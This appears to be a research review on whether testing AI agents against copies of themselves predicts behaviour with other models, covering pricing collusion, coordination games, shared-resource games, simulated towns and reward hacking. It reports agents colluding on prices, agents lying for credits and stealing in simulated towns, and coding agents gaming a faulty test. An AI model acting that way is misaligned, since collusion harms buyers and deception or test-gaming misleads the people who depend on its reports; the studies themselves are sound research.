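Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, studied two sellers that set prices by *Q-learning*. Each seller keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given both sellers' last prices. It tries prices at random, updates the table and experiments less over time. The two sellers learn together but keep separate tables, so they are training partners, not copies. The researchers measured collusion with an index that is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the highest joint profit.

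The sellers reached between 0.70 and 0.87 with their training partners. When the researchers froze the tables and matched sellers from runs that differed only in the random seed, collusion vanished and the sellers earned competitive profits on average.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test with 1,024 trained pairs and a similar index based on prices. The index fell from 0.669 with the training partner to 0.134 over 2,000 random matches with strangers. The average price fell from about 1.78 to 1.53, in a market where the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93. Strangers whose original pairs had settled on the same price did no better, so disagreement over the price was not the cause.

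The cause seems to be a lack of experience. As two sellers settle on a price, they visit fewer combinations of prices, and most of each table remains poorly trained. An unfamiliar rival quickly leads the seller into those parts, much as people did with the kitchen agents.

Earlier researchers believed that the sellers learned to punish rivals that undercut them, a strategy that would transfer better to new partners. If a researcher forces one seller to cut its price, the other does too, and then both return to the old level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same pattern when they forced a seller to raise its price, even though a price increase gives the other seller no reason to punish it. In 89% of pairs, the sellers returned to the same prices from every possible starting point. When the sellers faced a program that would cooperate until undercut and then compete forever, 77% of them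 undercut it within four rounds.

Collusion can still return or survive. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that sellers that kept learning in the new market returned to a fairly high level of collusion, but doubt that this would be practical because it happened slowly. They also trained sellers that could see only their own last price and so could not adapt to a particular rival. Where these sellers colluded in training, they colluded just as much with strangers. Competitors could therefore make collusion more robust by designing their algorithms alike, even if they trained them separately. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) reports that some Q-learning policies collude robustly even when the opponent chooses the best response to them.

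Language models can price high without first playing millions of rounds against one rival. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, set up markets with agents based on the model DeepSeek-R1. Two agents told to consider long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one of them was told to consider only the short run, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one lowered the markup only to 21%, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

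Mixing developers can push collusion either way. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets of four sellers with cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The sellers' index is again 0 for competitive profits and 1 for monopoly profits. In homogeneous markets it averaged 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT, whose prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. The buyers' index is 0 when buyers are as badly off as under a monopoly and 1 when they do as well as under competition. Each forecast is the average for the homogeneous markets of the models involved:

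| Models in the market | Sellers, forecast | Sellers, actual | Buyers, forecast | Buyers, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.29 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.32 | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek and GPT | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
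| All four | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.94 |

Buyers did about as well as forecast or better in every mixture, and almost as well as under competition when all four models were in the market. Sellers earned more than forecast when Gemini was one of two models, probably because Gemini always opened at 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05. Gemini and Claude lowered their prices at first but mostly stopped reacting after about 30 rounds, so a market that started high tended to stay high. With 20 runs per market, the results for individual pairs of models could be due to chance, though the evidence for the four-model market is somewhat stronger.

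A seller who relied on the homogeneous markets to choose between Gemini and DeepSeek would also pick the wrong model. Gemini scored three times as high as DeepSeek on the index in those markets, but in mixed markets with two sellers using each model, the DeepSeek sellers scored 0.87 and the Gemini sellers 0.59. The DeepSeek sellers charged slightly less and took many of the Gemini sellers' customers.

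## How alike language models are, within one model and across developers

Many of the worst failures with unfamiliar partners came from agents that had learned one game from scratch and had played only with their training partners. Language models from different developers, by contrast, learn from much of the same human-written text. The best argument for trusting tests of language models against copies of themselves is based on this overlap.

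Models trained on the same text may favor the same choices. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of a model play a *naming game*, in which two agents at a time each pick a name from a list. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. When the list contained the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly picked A, even before they had interacted with another agent. An agent that learns the lever game from scratch starts with no such preference.

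Language models can also explain themselves. The cooks who signaled a recipe by putting an onion on the counter could have named the recipe if they had shared a language. Language models can also adjust during a conversation without retraining. In the naming game, Llama 3.1 70B agents almost always kept a name that had just matched, and switched after 97% of mismatches. If models in general are this similar and this flexible, a copy is a fairly typical partner, and the problem is smaller than the reinforcement learning results suggest.

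### Practice with copies and play with people

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained GPT-3.5 on a negotiation game by self-play and then had it play with people. Two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls), and each player has private point values for them. They exchange messages, then each privately submits a claim. If the claims are compatible, both score; otherwise both get nothing. A player's reward is X + λY, where X is its own points and Y is its partner's. The game is cooperative at λ = 1 and purely competitive at λ = −1. At λ = 0, a player's reward is just its own points, but it still needs a deal to score.

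In each round of training, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers then trained the model on the conversations that scored above average. In the cooperative game, the average score rose from 0.7 to 12.1 with a copy and from 4.6 to a peak of 11.6 with people. At λ = 0, it rose from 0.4 to 5.8 with a copy and from 0.8 to 4.9 with people. The model had seen no human examples of the game, so practice with copies improved its play with people too.

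The next table shows how often games ended in a deal and how often they ended in an efficient deal, where neither player could gain points without the other losing some. The later figures come from the model after ten rounds of training.

| Outcome | With a copy, before | With a copy, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal, λ = 0 | 6.8% | 96.4% | 13.3% | 76.5% |
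| Deal, cooperative | 6.8% | 91.0% | 32.7% | 64.0% |
| Efficient deal, λ = 0 | 2.2% | 46.0% | 8.9% | 49.0% |
| Efficient deal, cooperative | 5.8% | 89.6% | 16.3% | 38.0% |

Testing the trained model against copies of itself would have overestimated how often it reached deals with people by 20 percentage points at λ = 0 and by 27 in the cooperative game. People caused some of the failures, for instance by not reading long messages to the end. But when Liao and colleagues left out the failed games at λ = 0, only the scores with copies rose during training. The model had mainly learned to follow the rules and to stop inventing items, which helps with any partner.

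In the purely competitive game, training made deals between copies more common. But even the best models routinely failed to reach a deal with people, and they did not improve against GPT-4. The equilibrium guarantee for such games does not help if training ends far from an equilibrium.

Liao and colleagues offer two explanations for the success in the other two versions. A model trained on text by many people may act like many different partners, so playing with copies resembles practice with a varied population. Or ten rounds may have been too few for the copies to develop private habits, in which case longer training could still produce them.

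### Mistakes in common

If shared text makes models alike, they should also make the same mistakes. Correct answers are poor evidence of similarity, since any two good models will agree on most of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looks instead at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In a set of 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

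After accounting for accuracy and other differences, the researchers found that this agreement was only 2 percentage points higher for models from the same company in the first set and 7 points higher in the second. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Similarity across developers may therefore grow as models improve.

Models from different developers also make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

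Such correlations greatly reduce the value of a second opinion. If k models have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as this number of independent votes:

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged the same items, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied probes that judge claims from a model's internal activity. It found an error correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted was nearly the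 same (9.8% within families and 8.9% across them).

These studies support the claim that different developers' models are alike, but offer only indirect evidence of how the models will perform as partners. Models may choose the same wrong answer because it would tempt any reader, and no model in these tests had to respond to another's move. Models that make similar errors can still behave differently when they interact, as the models from four developers did when they set prices in the same market.

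### How much more alike copies are

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured similarity between agents in teams. Each mixed team had equal numbers of three small models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B). The agents first answered a question alone, then revised their answers twice after seeing their teammates'. In the last round, agreement averaged 0.82 between agents on the same model and 0.76 between agents on different models. On math problems with free-form answers, the gap was as large as 0.15 in teams of six. Discussion makes answers more alike, so the models were probably less alike before it began.

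The researchers also measured how varied a team's answers were, expressed as the number of equally common answers that would give the same spread. A unanimous team scores 1, and a team split evenly between two answers scores 2. After discussion, 30 copies of the Qwen model scored 1.12 on difficult exam questions and 1.79 on math problems, while mixed teams of 30 scored 1.34 and 2.25. Adding two more developers' models made the answers a little more varied, but a mixed team of 30 still fell far short of 30 independent opinions.

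*CORE* (2025), by Pandey, Yang and colleagues, compared wording by pairing eight open models of 7 to 8 billion weights with one another and with copies of themselves. Each pair had 30 ten-turn conversations in cooperative, competitive and neutral settings. The researchers conclude that copies use a less varied vocabulary. Averaged over the eight models, copies used 6% to 10% fewer distinct words than the average of all 64 pairings. But their overall score for variety, which also counts repetition and the range of themes, was almost the same for copies as for all pairings in every setting.

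The choice of model made a much larger difference. In cooperative conversations, copies of the basic Llama 3.1 8B model used 434 distinct words, and copies of Qwen2.5-7B Instruct used 2,110. The study measured wording, not success at a task, so it doesn't show whether copies cooperate better or worse than a mixed pair.

### Conventions in populations of language models

The strongest evidence against the argument comes from choices with no right answer. In the main experiment by Ashery and colleagues, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs and chose from ten letters that did not include A. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. Every population settled on a shared letter, usually within 15 rounds, but the favored letters differed between models.

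Testing a single agent would not have revealed these preferences. When a Llama 3.1 70B agent with no memory chose between Q and M, it picked M 50.8% of the time, close enough to even that the difference could be chance. After two meetings, an agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time, but with the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Repeated meetings amplified this difference, and the populations came to favor M. A copy test is therefore the right way to find out which convention a population of copies will adopt.

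In larger populations, the result can become completely predictable. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a follow-up in which Flint and colleagues used four models and eleven pairs of words, and simulated large populations from each model's measured choice probabilities. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. Someone who repeated such a test with a single model might mistake the model's preference for a feature of the task. If a second developer's model reliably favored the other word, each model would pass a test against its own copies, but the two would fail to agree when first paired.

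Models also differ in how firmly they hold a convention. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the rival name. The share of such agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares twelve models and reports that two formed no convention, while two others kept theirs against every minority the researchers tried.

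In both studies, each population ran on one model. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), Minegishi, Feng and colleagues instead mixed large, medium and small models in equal numbers, usually from one developer. They gave each model a meaningless five-letter label and filled its agents' memories with that label, so the models in every population began in complete disagreement. In the prompt, they neither asked the agents to agree nor offered a reward for agreeing. In all seven model families they tested, the strongest model's label won most often. When 12 agents on a larger Claude model met 12 on a smaller one, the larger model's label won 81% of the time.

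The researchers' explanation is that a stronger model more consistently repeats whichever label is most common in its memory. They give each model a strength, w. Suppose that the first model's label makes up a share x of what the agents say, and the second model's label makes up the rest. In the researchers' equations, the first label gains ground when

w₁x > w₂(1 − x), or x > w₂ / (w₁ + w₂)

They estimated w at 3.44 for the largest Gemma 4 model and 2.52 for the smallest. If these values also hold when only these two models compete, the larger model's label should tend to win whenever its share is above 42%. Testing copies of either model alone could show that the copies reach agreement, but not which model would adopt the other's label.

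These agents gave up their old conventions, which the fixed agents in the lever game could not do. The argument for language models is therefore partly right, at least when agents meet many times. Two agents that meet once, with no chance to talk first, have no time to adapt. The evidence across developers is also thin. Minegishi and colleagues tested one such mixture, made up of a Gemma model and two Qwen models of similar size. The three labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, close to an even split.

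### When mixing helps and when it hurts

In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, agents that could not talk to one another played games of up to 15 rounds. In each round, every agent picked a number, and the group tried to make the sum equal a hidden target. In some games, the agents learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. In groups of two or three, copies of DeepSeek-V3 solved 93% of these games, copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 70%, and copies of Llama 3.3 solved 68%. Mixed groups of the same models solved 80%, so the copies' average of 77% predicted the mixed result well.

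In other games, the agents also learned how far off the sum was. Copies solved 70%, 64% and 41% of these, while mixed groups solved 14%, less than any single-model group of that size. A likely reason is that copies make better use of the more precise feedback because they react alike and divide a correction evenly. If two copies both pick 25 and learn that the sum is 20 too low, each can add 10 and finish. Two models that divide the correction differently will overshoot or undershoot.

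Mixing did better in medical diagnosis, where agents can pool what they know. In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three "doctor" agents discussed each case under a supervisor. The table shows how often the right diagnosis ranked in the top ten for rare diseases, and how often it ranked first for a set of complex cases.

| Doctors | Rare diseases, one model alone | Rare diseases, three doctors | Complex cases, one model alone | Complex cases, three doctors |
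|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 53.1% | 52.3% | 32.1% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.4% | 51.9% | 20.0% | 33.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.4% | 57.1% | 19.4% | 32.7% |
| One of each | – | 61.4% | – | 36.4% |

For rare diseases, the mixed team beat the average of the three single-model teams by almost 8 percentage points. For complex cases, it beat the o4-mini team by one case out of 165. The Gemini and Claude teams were also partly mixed, because o4-mini supervised every team. Its supervision may explain part of their large improvement on complex cases.

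Mixing also had a drawback, since a group can persuade a correct member to change its answer. In three of the four sets of cases, the mixed team got wrong between 7% and 14% of all cases that the best single model or single-model team got right, though the reverse happened more often. Minegishi and colleagues cite a study by Pappu and colleagues that suggests mixing is worthwhile when correct reasoning is easy to recognize. Teams of different models beat their best member under that condition, but plausible, wrong reasoning prevailed otherwise.

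### When copies do worse than a mixture

For rare diseases, three Gemini agents acting as doctors did worse together than one Gemini model alone, and Yuan and colleagues suspect that the copies reinforced one another's errors. Bertalanič and Fortuna saw something similar in teams of 30 Qwen copies. After discussing graduate-level science questions, the teams agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to 48% of them, compared with 11% when the agents instead saw answers to unrelated questions. A copy test may therefore overstate how often a mixed team would agree on a wrong answer.

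Models in a mixture also share some blind spots. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm. With independent rankings, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

Copies can also fail to coordinate because they react identically. If two Llama 3.1 agents in the naming game pick different names and immediately meet again, each usually switches to the other's name, so they fail to match again. The probabilities that Ashery and colleagues measured imply that the two would match only about 5% of the time. With a partner that kept its name, the same agent would match at least 95% of the time. In the number game, two copies that always pick the same number as each other can never reach an odd target, because their sum is even.

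Agents that make the same choice may also share a weakness. *The Clone Game* (2026) studies this risk in populations of learning agents, and uses *collision* for agents choosing the same action. If a share pₖ of the population chooses action k, two randomly chosen agents choose the same action with probability

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

When everyone in the button game presses red, this probability is 1. The population earns the highest possible score, and no agent can gain by switching. But an attack that works on agents that press red will work on all of them. *The Clone Game* proves that the chance of an attack aimed at a particular action carrying over from one agent to another equals the collision rate. An ordinary copy test would show the perfect score but not this shared vulnerability. A copy test that included the attack would reveal the vulnerability but overstate the damage to a population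 in which only some agents press red.

More variety reduces this risk but usually makes coordination somewhat worse. *The Clone Game* tests a learning method that gives agents a bonus for rare actions. Across six games defined by payoff tables, the average success rate of attacks fell from 61% to 47%, and the agents earned 94% of the total payoff achieved with a standard method. The agents were simple learning programs, so these figures do not carry over directly to language models.

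Using models from several developers may not add much variety in how agents cooperate. In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) put 540 agents in groups of four that drew on a shared stock, with each group running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick or Amazon Nova Pro. Each agent then stated how much it would take depending on how much the others took. Based on these answers, 92% of the Claude agents, 100% of the Llama agents and 95% of the Nova agents were of the same cooperative type, so an even mixture of the three models would have been about 96% that type. None of the agents were free riders, compared with roughly 30% of people in comparable studies.

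The environment contained no real dilemma, though. Every agent received whatever it requested, and no agent's choice could affect another's outcome, so there was nothing to gain from free riding. The human figures also come from a different game. Agents of the same type did not always act alike. Llama and Nova agents whose survival depended on how much they took said they would take much less when others took little than agents without that constraint did. The constraint hardly changed Claude agents' answers.

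## Language models in shared-resource games and simulated towns

Guo and colleagues' benchmark, OpenSocialJax, tests language models in two games where one agent's greed hurts the others. This could not happen in Downes and colleagues' experiment, because every agent received whatever it requested. OpenSocialJax puts five agents on a grid, where they earn points by eating apples. Each agent sees only nearby cells, learns only its own score and cannot send messages.

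A game consists of five trials of up to 400 steps each. The map and hidden rules stay the same throughout, and between trials each agent writes itself a short list of lessons. The researchers tested eight models, each in a team of five copies of itself. They also tested one mixed team of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and three open models: Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. Every team played both games with the same three seeds, each setting a different map and rules.

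### A river to clean and an orchard to spare

In the river game, apples grow only while a shared river is clean enough. Cleaning earns no points, and whoever reaches an apple first gets it. To clean, an agent must pick up two basic tools in the right order. Only 7 of the 16 possible ordered pairs have any effect, and agents must learn by trial what each pair does. Dark waste takes three treatments, two to lighten it and one to clear it.

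In the orchard game, the trees start full, and the challenge for agents is to leave some apples hanging. An eaten apple can grow back only while other apples hang nearby, fairly quickly if there are several and very slowly if there are one or two. Once agents have eaten a patch bare, it produces nothing for the rest of the trial. Apples are worth more at some stages of ripeness than at others, and agents learn which stages by eating them.

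Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both games when every agent was a copy of the same model. The table compares the five models that later formed the mixed team. The river figures are averages over the second to fifth trials.

| Model, in a team of copies | River: waste cells cleared or lightened in the first 50 steps | River: step of the first apple | Orchard: apples picked at the best-paying stage | Orchard: points per agent |
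|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 47 | 72% | 13.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 18 | 74 | 52% | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15 | 179 | 46% | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10 | 188 | 37% | 8.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 21 | 153 | 37% | 8.6 |

In the orchard, Claude agents averaged 0.84 points per apple, while the other four models averaged between 0.62 and 0.73. At those rates, the scores work out to about 16 apples per Claude agent and about 14 for each of the other agents. Claude's copies kept their orchard alive longer, but more of their lead came from picking apples at the right time.

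Copies also exploited one another. They started in different places and saw different things, so they took on different roles. In one river trial with five copies of GPT-6 Luna, one agent ate 39 apples without cleaning anything, while another cleaned 49 cells and ate none.

To measure how widely a team shared the work, Guo and colleagues calculated

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)

where each s is one agent's share of the cleaning. The result is 5 if all five clean equally and 1 if one agent does everything. It fell over the trials for nearly every model. In the Claude and Gemma 4 teams, total cleaning stayed high, so their agents had probably just divided the labor. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen and DeepSeek teams cleaned less in later trials and earned less, which looks like free riding.

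No team kept its orchard alive for a full trial. The team of Claude copies came closest, and did best in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all of them concluded that leaving apples uneaten was not worthwhile because the other agents, which were also copies of Claude, would eat them.

### Claude in the mixed team

In the river game, Claude kept cleaning when its teammates were other models. Its share of the cleaning grew over the trials, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning. Claude scored far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. Still, the mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's.

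Guo and colleagues conclude that a single cooperative agent can sustain the river, but Claude had some help. In one of the three mixed games, it noted that three of its four teammates were also treating waste. For the homogeneous teams, the researchers counted only cells that an agent turned into water. If they counted the mixed team's work the same way, an agent that cleared light waste got full credit for cells that others had partly cleaned. Claude had chosen to clear light waste in that game, so its share of the cleaning may look larger than it was.

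In the orchard, Claude lost its lead in the mixed team, and its score fell to the level of the other models. Only some of the others gained, and only slightly, so the team probably scored below the copy-test forecast of 10.1 points, the average of the five models' scores among copies. The mixed team's orchard ran out about as early as those of the weaker models' own teams. Claude still picked apples at their most valuable stage, but it stopped leaving them to regrow. One of its lessons for the next trial was "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast."

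### Why one cooperator could sustain only the river

Agents cannot undo each other's cleaning, so one agent that can clear waste at least as fast as it returns can keep the river clean even if the other four do nothing.

When one agent leaves an apple uneaten, the others can still eat it. Suppose five agents share a patch of S apples and each eats r apples per step. Without regrowth, the patch is bare after S/(5r) steps. If one agent stops eating, the patch lasts S/(4r) steps, only 25% longer, and that agent gets nothing. Regrowth helps little, because it slows as the patch empties.

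Claude also tried to defend the apples. Agents in the orchard game can fire a beam that sends another agent back to a starting point and freezes it for 12 steps. That is only 3% of a trial, although the agent also has to walk back. In one game, Claude noted that hitting the greediest agent once or twice had not stopped it.

The incentives in the orchard and river games also differ. Guo and colleagues measured them with teams of five GPT-6 Luna agents, telling anywhere from none to all of them to care about the group and the rest to care only about their own score. In the orchard, selfish agents earned more than cooperative ones however many of their teammates cooperated. In the river game, a selfish agent did very well among four cooperative ones. But a single cooperative agent among four selfish ones earned more than agents did in an entirely selfish team, because apples grow in that game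 only if someone cleans the river.

Cleaning can be the best choice even for a selfish agent if its teammates will not do enough of it, so Claude's persistence in cleaning the river is weak evidence of generosity.

The GPT-6 Luna copies in these teams differed only in their instructions, yet the teams showed the same contrast between the games as the mixed team did. Testers with access to only one model could use such instructions to imitate less cooperative partners, but they would still have to guess how selfish other developers' models are. The mixed-team result comes from one combination of models on three maps per game. The agents also couldn't talk to each other, and they might have agreed to spare the apples if they could.

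### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* studied a much longer and less controlled interaction. Ten agents lived for 15 days in a simulated town with more than 40 places. They had over 120 tools for moving, talking, voting, writing and trading, and each had a role, such as explorer or conflict mediator. An agent died if it ran out of energy, which it had to buy with credits, or if the others voted to remove it.

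The rules prohibited violence, theft and arson, but the agents had tools to punch, steal and burn down buildings. The prompt listed punching as one way to regain influence, but also said that violence was a crime. The researchers wanted to see whether agents would give in to such temptations, so the rates below probably overstate how often the models would misbehave in ordinary work.

Four towns each ran on a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed all four. The violation rate is the percentage of a model's actions that broke these rules:

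| Model | Survivors in its own town | Violation rate in its own town | Agents in the mixed town | Violation rate in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 3 | 4.2% |
| Grok | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 3 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude | 10 of 10 | 0% | 2 | 0.04% |

The Grok agents all died within about four days, after a wave of fights, thefts and arson. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly broke any rules, but they neglected their own survival and died within a week.

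### A forecast from the single-model towns

A tester who had seen only the four homogeneous towns could forecast the mixed town by weighting each model's rate by its number of seats, as in the earlier formula for mixtures:

(3 × 5.3% + 3 × 4.6% + 2 × 0.4% + 2 × 0%) / 10 ≈ 3.1%

Weighting the mixed town's rates in the same way gives about 1.5%, half the forecast. Grok accounts for about four fifths of the difference. The forecast was for five survivors, three Gemini agents and two Claude agents, but only three agents survived.

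This calculation is only an illustration, because some agents acted much more often than others. The two Claude agents took 8,168 actions and the three Grok agents took 2,277. The published rates imply roughly 5,200 actions for Gemini and 1,000 for GPT-5-mini, so Claude took about half of all actions in the town. Weighting by actions instead of seats gives a forecast of 2.3% and an observed rate of 1.4%, so the forecast is still too high, but by less. A tester could not have made this weighted forecast in advance, because nobody knew how active each agent would be.

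A forecast of the total number of crimes errs in the other direction. Emergence AI, the company that built the towns, published totals in its announcement of *Emergence World*: 683 for Gemini, 183 for Grok, 2 for GPT-5-mini, 0 for Claude and 352 for the mixed town. Weighted by seats, the homogeneous towns predict

0.3 × 683 + 0.3 × 183 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 ≈ 260

crimes, fewer than the 352 that the company counted. The total depends on how long agents live and how much they do, as well as on how often they misbehave. Grok's total, for example, is low for such a violent town because its agents died so early.

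The researchers ran each town several times and got similar overall outcomes, but they report figures from only one run of each. They also used cheaper models instead of each developer's best. The exact errors of these forecasts are therefore a poor guide to other mixtures or to current frontier models.

### Why Grok agents became more peaceful

The researchers suggest that the peaceful majority in the mixed town restrained the Grok agents. They use the term *normative drift* for a shift in an agent's behavior toward the norms of the agents around it.

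But Grok agents may have fought less because they met fewer agents that hit back. In the all-Grok town, the first victim of a punch returned it within a minute, and five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. Suppose Grok agents fought only one another, and each fought in proportion to the number of other Grok agents in town. Each had nine Grok neighbors in the all-Grok town and two in the mixed one, so its rate would fall from 4.6% to about 1.0% without any change in its policy. That would explain most of the drop to 0.4%.

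The comparison also does not separate the effect of the neighbors from the effect of the roles. In the homogeneous towns, each model played all ten roles. In the mixed town, Gemini played only the resource strategist Flora, the behavior analyst Mira and the conflict mediator Anchor. Flora and Mira committed 216 of the town's 237 violations, while Anchor committed 3, even though its role encouraged physical confrontations. Gemini's average therefore depends heavily on two agents. A fairer comparison would match each agent in the mixed town with the agent that played the same role in its model's homogeneous town.

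### Did Claude's good behavior break down?

In announcing *Emergence World*, Emergence AI said that Claude agents adopted "coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in a mixed town, and suggested that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from others. Desmarais repeated the claim in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, writing that Claude agents contributed to the crime in the mixed town despite being peaceful in their own. ThePrint quoted a Reddit user who claimed to be on the team and said that Claude models "stole and intimidated" in the mixed town.

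These statements are true, but they describe three acts out of 8,168. One agent, the risk researcher Kade, committed all three on the tenth day, threatening Flora once and stealing from it twice. Flora had already burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. The other Claude agent broke no rules. Kade's count may be one too high, because one of the three acts was a threat and the paper's table is supposed to cover only punches, thefts and arson.

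Kade took 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town without a violation. At its mixed-town rate of 3 violations in 4,122 actions, it would have been expected to commit about 1.3 there, so its clean record among copies could be partly luck. More importantly, nobody in the all-Claude town burned down Kade's home. The same policy might have led Kade to retaliate there too if a copy had given it a reason. Similarly, the larger models in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's Prisoner's Dilemma always cooperated with their copies but soon defected against a partner that defected.

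The episode shows that an agent with a spotless record among copies of itself may still attack when provoked. It is weak evidence that Claude had adopted its neighbors' norms, because Kade attacked only the agent that had wronged it, and only on one day.

### Three totals for one town

Desmarais and the company's announcement report 352 crimes in the mixed town, while the research paper reports 237. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, repeats the company's totals for single-model towns but gives none for the mixed town.

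The paper's count of 237 is meant to include only successful uses of the tools for punching, stealing and arson. The paper also gives a third total of 600, from a language model that classified every action in the town. This total is inflated because the classifier counted failed attempts, and even diary entries about a crime, as separate violations. The classifier also counted suspected lies.

Neither the announcement nor the paper explains the 352. The company may have first used a broader definition of crime, perhaps one that included threats. This seems more likely than the figures coming from different runs, since the dates in the announcement fit those in the paper's logs. Until someone explains the difference, the announcement's 352 and the paper's 237 should each be compared only with other counts from the same source.

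### Lies that the crime count misses

The violation rates exclude deception, which agents can commit just by talking. To find it, the researchers had the classifier flag suspicious statements, then checked these against the town's records of credits, votes and actions. In the most common lie, an agent that still had credits asked others for money, claiming that it had none and was about to shut down.

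The checks confirmed 18 deceptive statements in the all-Claude town, 5 in the Gemini town, 4 in the Grok town and none in the GPT-5-mini town. The Claude town had the most confirmed deception despite having no crime, and its count excludes 11 statements from experiments in which agents spread false claims on purpose. Weighting the four counts by seats predicts about 6 deceptive statements in the mixed town, half the 12 that the researchers confirmed, although the same method overestimated the rate of violations.

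Claude agents committed more crimes in the mixed town but deceived less. At least 10 of the 12 confirmed deceptive statements there came from Gemini agents, and none came from Claude agents. This difference could easily be due to chance. One lie told to five agents counts as five statements, and all the flagged statements in the Claude town came from only about six episodes. At that rate, two Claude agents would be expected to produce about one episode.

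### How cheating spreads among coding agents

The towns differed in too many ways to show how merely seeing another agent break a rule affects an agent's behavior. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, isolated this effect in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy a test. An agent could honestly submit a correct program that failed or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

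Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected. An automatic check accepted any code that passed the visible tests, including cheats. Vaid often placed a cheat in the record and changed one detail at a time, which makes it fairly clear what caused the agents to copy it.

All the live teams were homogeneous. The first 14 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and the last three repeated important conditions with other models, one at a time. This table shows how often agents cheated depending on the number of accepted cheats in the record:

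| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

A test with a single GPT-4.1 agent would usually find nothing wrong. A large enough team of copies would probably expose the problem, because only one of them has to start. If each of n agents independently cheats with probability p in the first round, the chance that at least one does is

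1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.09, this is 31% with 4 agents and 78% with 16.

A mixed team may have a different problem, since one model can supply the first cheat and another can copy it. Suppose that one agent submits its code, and then a GPT-4.1 agent sees the result. If the first agent is also GPT-4.1, the second cheats with probability

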